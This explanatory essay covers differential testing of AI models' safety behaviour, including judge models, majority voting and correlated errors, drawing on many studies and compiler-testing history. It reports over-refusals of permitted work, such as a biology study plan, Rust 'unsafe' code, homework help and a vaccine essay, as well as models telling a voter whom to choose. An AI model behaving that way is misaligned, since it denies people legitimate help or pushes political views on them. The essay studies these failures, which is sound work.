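If five varied answers to a prompt all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed every rule. Zhang and colleagues found several prompts where this seems to be true. When a user asks for risky information that also has legitimate research uses, a model that helps may break a safety rule, while one that refuses breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". When asked about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both broke the rule to keep an objective point of view, though it is hard to say what a neutral answer would be.

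Such a prompt resembles a C program with undefined behaviour, because neither has a single right result. The proper fix is to edit the specification rather than report all five models as faulty.

The rules can also be too loose to separate a good answer from a mediocre one. In one prompt, a user who feels in danger asks how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others. The judges passed every answer, so for a safety tester this disagreement is a false positive. All five models passed on 17.9 percent of the prompts they disagreed on.

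Two studies from 2026 support the idea that unclear rules produce disagreement. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 customer-service cases around vague clauses in Amazon's returns policy, such as the requirement that an item be "unused". Four models playing the service agent often reached different outcomes in identical cases, and each agreed with itself more than with the others. Human annotators also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. But every case was deliberately ambiguous, so the study doesn't measure how often models disagree when a policy is clear.

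*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had models label real conversations using detailed written definitions of harm. Three leading models still disagreed in 191 cases. Some of the largest groups of disagreements came from problems in the definitions, such as a rule about slurs that conflicted with an exception for educational uses. By contrast, when GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, it had flagged too much in 93 percent of cases. It reacted to alarming words and ignored the exceptions, for instance by treating fictional characters as real victims. Two of the five OpenAI models in the study by Zhang and colleagues were also "mini" versions, so some of their disagreements may have a similar cause.

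Training is another source of differences. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind changes to the rules, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them, and cannot cover every situation. Zhang and colleagues judged GPT-4o, first released in 2024, against rules dated April 2025. *BMMS* (2026) put models under pressure and measured how often each violated the Model Spec's hard constraints. The rate was 41.5 percent for GPT-4o and 31.7 percent for the much newer GPT-5.5, compared with 22.0 and 23.2 percent for two models from other developers. If OpenAI's models break its firmest rules more often than other developers' models do, a disagreement between two OpenAI models could easily come from imperfect training, even where the rule is clear.

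Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, argue that both disagreement and agreement between models can be misleading signs of whether rules are faulty. Models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the document, and they may all resolve a real contradiction in the same way and so show no disagreement.

Their alternative is to examine the text without running the models on test prompts. They split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts within each group. For every conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved it. This produced 13 reports and cost about $56 in total. Two human reviewers confirmed five of the reports. In one confirmed case, a developer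 wants a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. The model should translate without comment under one rule but point out the false premise under another.

Claude did much worse when it received the entire document in one prompt and simply looked for conflicts. The reviewers rejected all 16 conflicts it reported. It often overlooked a nearby exception that resolved the apparent conflict. The judges in the twelve-model study had a different task, but they also received the whole document at once and could have missed exceptions in the same way. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the all-fail prompts a person confirmed as faults in the rules. Many of those prompts may also share one underlying contradiction, so their number is a poor guide to how many rules need fixing.

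### Over-refusals and lone dissenters

Some of the disagreements did expose errors by particular models, and the clearest were over-refusals. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused to provide a study plan in synthetic biology, an ordinary request from a student. Zhang and colleagues blame an overly cautious response from a separate filter that Anthropic had added to Opus to block dangerous biology. The two Claude models had the same developer and written rules but different safeguards, and comparing them revealed the problem with the filter.

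In a second case of over-refusal, several larger models refused a request for code that uses "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. "Unsafe" is a standard Rust feature that marks code the compiler does not fully check for memory errors, and it has nothing to do with hacking. Smaller versions of the models answered, possibly because they had received less safety training. A tester who assumed that the more capable model is usually right would have wrongly concluded that the smaller models had made the mistake.

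Other splits are harder to judge. When a user asked for a viral meme to make vaping attractive to teenagers, some models refused and others wrote memes that encourage teenagers to quit. Neither response gave the user what they wanted, so both are safe, but they count as a disagreement because the strategies differ.

A standard deviation can miss a single model that disagrees with the rest, so the team used a separate test for outliers. A model is an outlier on a prompt if its score differs by at least 4 points from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. The model that scored 0 when the rest scored 5 would qualify. Because the rule allows two exceptions, up to three models can be outliers together.

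Grok 4 had the most outlier responses, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok tended to comply when other models declined. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote a stand-up routine about suicide and self-harm for a user who asked for shocking material with no warnings. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, Grok recommended Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden, while most of the other models presumably declined to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, complied with fewer than 10 percent of the high-disagreement requests. It and two other Claude models refused to write a letter in the voice of a grieving user's dead father. It also refused to write a simple sorting function for a student with an assignment due the next day, and offered to teach the student instead.

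The voting advice is a convincing failure, since probably no developer wants its model to tell people how to vote. The letter and the homework are closer to policy choices. An outlier test treats the majority as the standard, so it would also have flagged the one library that got a certificate rule right in the frankencerts study. Zhang and colleagues say many of their examples show undesired behaviour, but they don't give the share of all outliers that do.

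The study under-represents the most dangerous requests, because the models that wrote the prompts often refused to produce ones about serious biological or chemical risks. Yet developers' rules overlap most on requests for help with such weapons, and a difference between two models would be most informative there. Value scores may also be a poor guide to refusals. When Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, the model generally did not become more willing to comply. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model's refusals follow something closer to fixed rules than to the preferences that the 0-to-6 scale measures.

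In an accompanying blog post, Zhang and colleagues name two further biases. The values came from conversations with Claude, and the models that scored the answers were mostly Claude models. They also accept that differences in training data and methods probably caused some of the divergence.

### An essay that every OpenAI model refused to write

One prompt asked for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. All five OpenAI models refused, and the judges decided that each had broken the rules. The judges cited principles that no topic is off limits and that a model should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues add that the Model Spec contains a similar example, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The Spec's example of a good answer provides the plan, while its example of a bad answer begins by asking the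 user to justify the business ethically.

The comparison with tobacco is debatable. The tobacco example warns models against moralising about a legal company, whereas the vaccine essay would argue for a factual claim that the evidence contradicts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also limits the principle of open discussion to cases where the model isn't causing significant harm, and a persuasive essay against vaccination might do so. However, OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override with an explicit instruction, and this user explicitly asked for a one-sided essay, which makes the refusals look like over-refusals.

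If the judges were right, this is a case of false agreement, which they found only because they checked the answers against a written document.

All five models failed on 0.7 percent of the prompts where they agreed, compared with 9.7 percent where they disagreed most. But models agree far more often than they disagree. If 5 percent of a tester's prompts were in the high-disagreement group and the other 95 percent in the low one, these shared failures would make up 0.49 percent of all prompts in the high group and 0.67 percent in the low group. A tester who examined only disagreements would therefore miss more than half of them.

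## False alarms and the question of which model is wrong

When two models disagree, a tester still has to determine whether either answer broke a safety rule and, if so, which one. Csmith, which generates C programs for testing compilers, prevents most false positives by avoiding the kinds of undefined behaviour listed in the C standard. No comparable list exists for prompts, so testers of language models have to sort out false positives after running the tests.

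### Five kinds of harmless disagreement

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | Closest equivalent in compiler testing |
|---|---|---|
| Several acceptable answers | Two models suggest different safe ways to calm a panic attack | Unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose any of several options |
| Different lawful policies | One company's model helps to market tobacco and another's declines | Details that the standard leaves to each compiler, such as the size of an integer |
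| Unequal ability | A small model misreads a question and gives a useless answer | An ordinary bug, but of a kind the tester isn't looking for |
| A filter around one model | Separate software blocks the prompt before the model receives it | A test that never reached the compiler |
| An error by the judge | A judge model labels a safe refusal as unsafe | A bug in the test generator |

Models can disagree because more than one answer is acceptable or because they follow different policies. These cases resemble undefined behaviour in C, since the rules allow more than one answer. Even when the rules allow only one answer, a weak model, a filter or a mistaken judge can cause a false positive.

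It is also harder to choose a good judge when an item has more than one acceptable rating. Testers usually check a judge against one "gold" label per item, combined from several people's ratings, so a judge that gives a different but defensible rating scores lower. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the judge that scored best in such checks performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several correct ratings.

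Yang and colleagues had a similar policy problem with compilers, so they sorted them into roughly three groups by integer size and compared them only within a group. AI companies are harder to group. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares five companies' terms of use. All five prohibit illegal activities and incitement to violence, but only Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly prohibit designing weapons, and only Anthropic explicitly prohibits attacks on critical infrastructure. The differences are probably smaller in practice, because a general ban on illegal activity covers most such uses. The terms also bind users, and a company may train its model to refuse things that its terms never mention.

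Asking the models about their policies doesn't help much. Mittal had four models describe their rules for 45 categories of harm and sorted the answers by type, such as "always refuse" or "refuse unless certain conditions hold". All four gave the same type of rule in only 5 categories, partly because o4-mini gave no testable rule in 13. The stated rules also predicted behaviour poorly. Llama 3.3's stated rule was "always refuse" in 36 categories, but it refused only 56 percent of a set of plainly harmful prompts.

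Differences in ability can be large even between leading models. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), models tried to identify a Wikipedia article by asking yes-or-no questions. Kimi K3 won 56 of 68 games and Claude Opus 5 won 28. A gap like that would be useful to a compiler tester, but a safety tester can ignore it unless the weaker model's mistakes are dangerous, such as giving a wrong drug dose.

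In the same experiment, filters on the services that host GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 rejected some prompts made up of many Wikipedia articles, while the other four providers accepted the same text. The researchers traced Kimi's rejections to 3 of 1,024 articles by repeatedly halving the prompt, which took 105 calls. The articles were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged under Mao and a Hong Kong activist. The filter was also inconsistent, letting one prompt through twice and then blocking it ten times in a row.

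A tester who counted these rejections as refusals would blame the model for a decision that other software made. *Harm or Humor* (2026) therefore separates refusals that a model writes from blocks in which the service returns nothing. Blocks affected fewer than 1 percent of its samples. A block can still be a failure of the product, as with the filter that stopped Claude Opus 4 from giving a student a study plan in synthetic biology.

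Judge models often label safe answers unsafe because the topic is dangerous. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers from models that accept spoken input. The judge labelled 43 of the 314 safe answers unsafe and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the answering model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. If a tester used this judge to compare a model that explains its refusals with one that refuses in a single sentence, many of the disagreements would be false alarms.

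Judges don't all err in the same direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge differed from human labels on 13.6 percent of items, most often by calling harmless text hateful. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm under one set of instructions. Another judge's safety filter often stopped it from grading the worst answers, so many of those answers were missing from its results.

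A bug in the tester's software can also create a disagreement. In the Wikipedia game, a program was supposed to discard answers that had been cut off for length, but it didn't recognise the label Google's service used for them. It treated fragments of Gemini's unfinished reasoning as moves, and Gemini lost all eight of the largest games. After the researchers fixed the error, Gemini won six of eight.

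Compiler testers also had false alarms. Regehr, in *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?*, estimates that the test generator Csmith contained about as many bugs per line of code as an average compiler. His team tried to check every shortened test by hand before reporting a bug, and sometimes found that the test was invalid. They still found ten or more compiler bugs for each bug in Csmith, because there were many compilers to test and each Csmith bug needed fixing only once.

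### Prompts on which experts disagree

Hand-checking works for C because the language standard usually settles which result is right. But for some prompts, even experts can't agree on which answers are safe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers to people who seemed to be in distress.

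The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote 90 prompts that varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists independently scored the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. They didn't know which model had written each answer.

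The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for the chatbot's statement of its limits to 0.295 for active listening. For the two harm factors, it was 0.161 and 0.186.

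The three raters disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where their scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean. They disagreed least about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, where the average was 0.46 points.

Later interviews suggested that each psychiatrist consistently applied a different standard. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and Expert C about whether the answer suited the person's culture and circumstances. Expert C also wanted each chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 answers 2 on how well they stated the chatbot's limits. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist. Expert C gave a 2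 to 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A scored 4 on this factor.

The study provides stronger evidence that experts use different standards than that they disagree about which answers are dangerous. Average scores across all factors were fairly high, between 3.6 and 4.2. If most answers are of similar quality, small differences of opinion account for much of the variation and lower the intraclass correlation. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score on the harm factors is good or bad.

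Three raters is a small sample, but a larger group also disagreed. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference that year, and the responses split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness.

More specific rules seem to reduce the problem. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The clinicians' agreement beyond chance was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and a judge model using the same form reached 0.81 against their consensus. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form, so outsiders might agree less. Three clinicians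 rated each conversation, and they still split two to one on 25 percent of ratings.

A detailed form makes raters consistent, but someone has to choose its criteria. Suppose one model reminds a suicidal user that it is an AI and another only recommends a doctor. Expert C would fault the model that gave no reminder, and Expert A would fault neither. Unless the developer has a rule on whether the reminder is required, the expert who reviews the case determines whether the tester records a safety failure. Jafari and colleagues recommend that people look more closely at cases with this kind of disagreement rather than average the ratings.

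### Why most flags can be false

Even when harmless disagreements are uncommon, they can outnumber real failures. Suppose a tester gives two models 10,000 prompts, and on 100 of them exactly one of the two models fails. The comparison flags all 100. On the other 9,900 prompts, the models differ harmlessly 8 percent of the time, which adds 792 flags. Of the 892 flagged prompts, 100, or about 11 percent, are real failures.

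A randomly chosen prompt has a 1 percent chance of exposing one of these failures, so reviewing flagged prompts is about eleven times as productive. Yet eight out of nine flags are false. In general, if exactly one model fails on a share *r* of prompts and the models differ harmlessly on a share *h* of the rest:

share of flags that are real = r / (r + (1 − r) × h)

The share of flags that are real failures falls as failures become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts made one model fail, a flagged prompt would still be about twelve times as likely as a random one to reveal a failure, but only 1.2 percent of flags would be real. In the study of twelve models, by contrast, most of the prompts that divided OpenAI's models exposed a violation, partly because violations were common even on random prompts.

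A tester can raise the share of flags that are real failures by screening either the prompts or the flags. The next table shows the effect of each. The first screen keeps only prompts on risky topics, which make up 2,000 of the prompts and contain 80 of the 100 failures. The second compares answers to all the prompts but keeps only the flags where one answer looks seriously harmful, assuming that this keeps 80 percent of the real failures and 10 percent of the harmless disagreements.

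| Screening | Real failures flagged | Harmless flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 792 | 11% |
| By topic, models differ harmlessly on 8% | 80 | 154 | 34% |
| By topic, models differ harmlessly on 20% | 80 | 384 | 17% |
| By severity | 80 | 79 | 50% |

Topic screening works much less well if risky topics also produce more harmless disagreements, which they may, since companies' policies differ on many of these topics. Screening by severity looks better here, but it needs a judge that can recognise a harmful answer. Both screens also discard 20 of the 100 failures. That loss is acceptable if reviewers have time for only 200 prompts, but not if the tester needs to find every failure.

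### Majority votes and correct minorities

With only two models, the tester can't tell from a comparison which one is wrong. With three or more, the tester can suspect whichever model differs from the majority, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that votes between independently trained models can beat a specialised checking model on reasoning problems if the models' errors are not too correlated.

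Voting does not take into account the evidence for each answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a system in which copies of one model played three medical specialists. When asked whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the copy playing the radiologist correctly answered yes. The copies playing the cardiologist and the internist answered that the ventricles were normal, and the system adopted their answer without checking the scan again.

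*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had the correct answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, which helped wrong answers win the vote. Differential testing would therefore have flagged most of the vote's errors, but using the vote to decide which models were wrong would have marked the correct models as wrong.

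A vote can also end in a tie. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that they had never seen compilers split without a clear consensus. In July of that year, Regehr reported a program on which six compilers split three to three. The program tested whether −3 is at least as large as a one-bit variable that held 0. GCC, CompCert and KCC evaluated the comparison as false, while Clang and the compilers from Intel and Microsoft evaluated it as true.

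The obvious answer is no, but C has two ways to compare whole numbers. If it treats them as unsigned, meaning never negative, −3 becomes a huge positive number and the answer is yes. Which comparison applies depends on how the C standard treats a one-bit variable inside the comma operator, a rarely used construction. Regehr was at first fairly sure that "no" was right, but later added that the question was more subtle than he had thought. One reader then removed the comma operator and found that Microsoft's compiler still gave yes, which was wrong on any reading of the standard. So of the three compilers that gave yes, one had a real bug and the other two may have followed a defensible reading. Reputation would not have settled the vote either, because KCC and CompCert were research compilers that had been tested relatively little.

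All the compilers in a comparison can also be wrong at once. In *The problem with differential testing*, Cuoq (2013) describes a program he wrote to find pairs of numbers whose product changes when the computer rounds it twice. It should have printed many pairs, but it printed none when he compiled it with either GCC or Clang. Both compilers had replaced the check for a difference with one that compared a number with itself. Both also appeared to use the same software, LLVM, to generate machine code, so a single bug may have caused both failures.

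If enough compilers agree, their behaviour can become the rule. Regehr gives the example of dividing the smallest possible integer by −1 and taking the remainder. He thought that the 1999 C standard defined the result, but most compilers treated the operation as undefined, and the next version of the standard made it undefined. The change did little harm in C, but an AI developer that rewrote its safety rules to match what most models already do could turn a shared failure into official policy.

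### Nine judges with about two votes

Testers also have several judge models vote, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For every pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

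To measure how far the judges' mistakes overlapped, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between the errors of every two judges. It is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

This estimates how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps:

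| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

However many judges there are, the total can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.56.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1 percent) were wrong. On the other 22 of the 51 items, the judges disagreed, but all their answers were wrong.

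The panel's vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 points on the main set, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

Many of these items were hard for people too, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which the 100 people disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the people gave the same answer, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. These three sets of questions did not involve safety. A fourth set, in which the judges picked the better of two answers, included some safety questions, and the panel had 1.99 effective votes on that set.

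In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three newer judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each choose the better answer in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60, which gave the three of them 1.37 effective votes. Individual judges were right 71 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time.

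Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of effective votes does not predict how accurate a majority will be. In another test, adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading judges from different companies.

### Better ways to assign blame

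Instead of taking a vote, a tester can use a reference that they have good reason to trust. The C compiler CompCert has a mathematical proof that its output has the same meaning as its input, at least for programs that follow the C standard. When Regehr compared it with GCC and Clang on a million random programs, the only error he found was in GCC. CompCert still needed testing, because Yang and colleagues had found bugs in parts of an earlier version that the proof did not cover.

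No language model has been proven correct, so a trusted model can only be one that fails less often. Suppose the trusted model fails on 1 percent of prompts and the model under test fails on 2 percent, independently. The model under test then fails alone on 0.02 × 0.99 = 1.98 percent of prompts, and the trusted model fails alone on 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.98 percent. A tester who always blamed the model under test would be wrong in about a third of the cases where only one model fails.

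For some tasks, a tool can replace the reference model. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took a majority vote over 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. Letting the same model reason further rarely changed the result. Running a program to compute the answer corrected more errors than it introduced, but few safety questions have an answer that a program can compute.

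Testers therefore have to check most safety disagreements against the written rules. A judge can grade each answer separately against the rules of the company whose model wrote it, so that a difference in policy doesn't count as a failure. The judge can also make mistakes. If it made them as often as the one in *SARSteer*, and independently, it would confirm about 98 of the 100 real failures among the 892 flags. It would also wrongly fault at least one answer in about 202 of the 792 harmless disagreements. The tester would be left with about 300 flags, about a third of them real.

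People can then review those 300, which takes one reviewer 25 hours at five minutes each, compared with 74 hours for all 892. They can catch cases where a judge misclassified an explained refusal as a harmful answer, and check whether a filter intervened. If informed reviewers still disagree after reading the rule, the case should go to whoever writes the rules, because a vote would hide the problem.

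## Why different models make the same mistakes

Comparing systems cannot expose a mistake that they all make in the same way. Premise 4 of differential testing, that the systems do not all fail alike, concerns how often they share mistakes. In the 1980s, engineers made a similar assumption about software for aircraft and railways, and two computer scientists tested it on a large scale.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

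In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the versions run side by side and vote on each output. Swedish State Railways used two such programs around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to test critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever the versions agreed.

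Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for an anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 true-or-false results, and it failed if any differed from those of a trusted reference program.

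Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 inputs on which another failed.

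### Why hard inputs produce shared failures

Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. All it takes is that some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. Two separately written programs both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and over all inputs this gives:

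share of inputs on which both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the models failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be the first term alone. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failure more likely.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10 percent of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 we would expect if their failures were independent.

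Knight and Leveson suspected that something like this had happened, since the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. They also suggested a compatible explanation, that compilers and ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

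The critics blamed casual programming and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics also pointed to their own later experiment, in which identical faults were rare. But that experiment counted faults in the code, not inputs on which programs failed together, so it didn't test whether the programs failed independently. Faults that look unrelated, in different parts of two programs, can still make both fail on the same input. The experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

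Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce a result has also failed, which is true of an aircraft in flight. Joseph's objection matters more for differential testing than it did in the original dispute, because a tester can detect a failure when two programs fail in different ways. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on how many inputs could have produced matching wrong outputs.

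A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Comparison is still useful despite both results. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three programs failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, while a single program failed on about 70.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

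Programs from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of the 158 cross-system pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Most of the faulty programs made a mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle also covers them. None of the accepted programs written by Codex failed, so a comparison with any of them would have exposed the mistake.

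### Wrong answers that models share

Language models tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
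|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points when both models came from the same company.

The random baseline probably exaggerates how unusual these shared mistakes are. Many questions have one tempting wrong option that two people would also tend to choose independently. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, since two models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same mistake. As models improve, these questions may make up more of those they are marked wrong on, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

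Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Without a correction, good models look alike simply because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent for two models that are right half the time. The measure, called CAPA, has the same form as the kappa for agreement between judges:

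CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on a question, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their observed agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. CAPA uses the average over all questions.

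Expected agreement is how often two hypothetical, independent models would agree. Each gives the right answer the same average probability as the real model it stands for, and splits the rest evenly among the wrong options. With four options and an average of 0.8 for both models, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.72, CAPA is (0.72 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.19. Independent models score 0, and a higher score means that two models' mistakes overlap more.

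Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Their similarity measure, CAPA, treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, so tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys can also raise the score.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Two papers from 2026 add evidence, although one of them also tested older models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each forecast's error was the probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, and Spiro concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with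 noise".

The correlation is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters independently pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The forecasts have a variance of 1/12 and the outcomes a variance of 1/4, so the errors correlate at (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. A better sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

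Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement is a sign of correctness. The main experiment measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question 50 times. The correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and the test. On 77 percent of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. So although repeated sampling filters out random differences between models, it does not remove mistakes that a model makes consistently.

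In a smaller check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The expected share in the table accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters, so it is a fairer baseline than random choice.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
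| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

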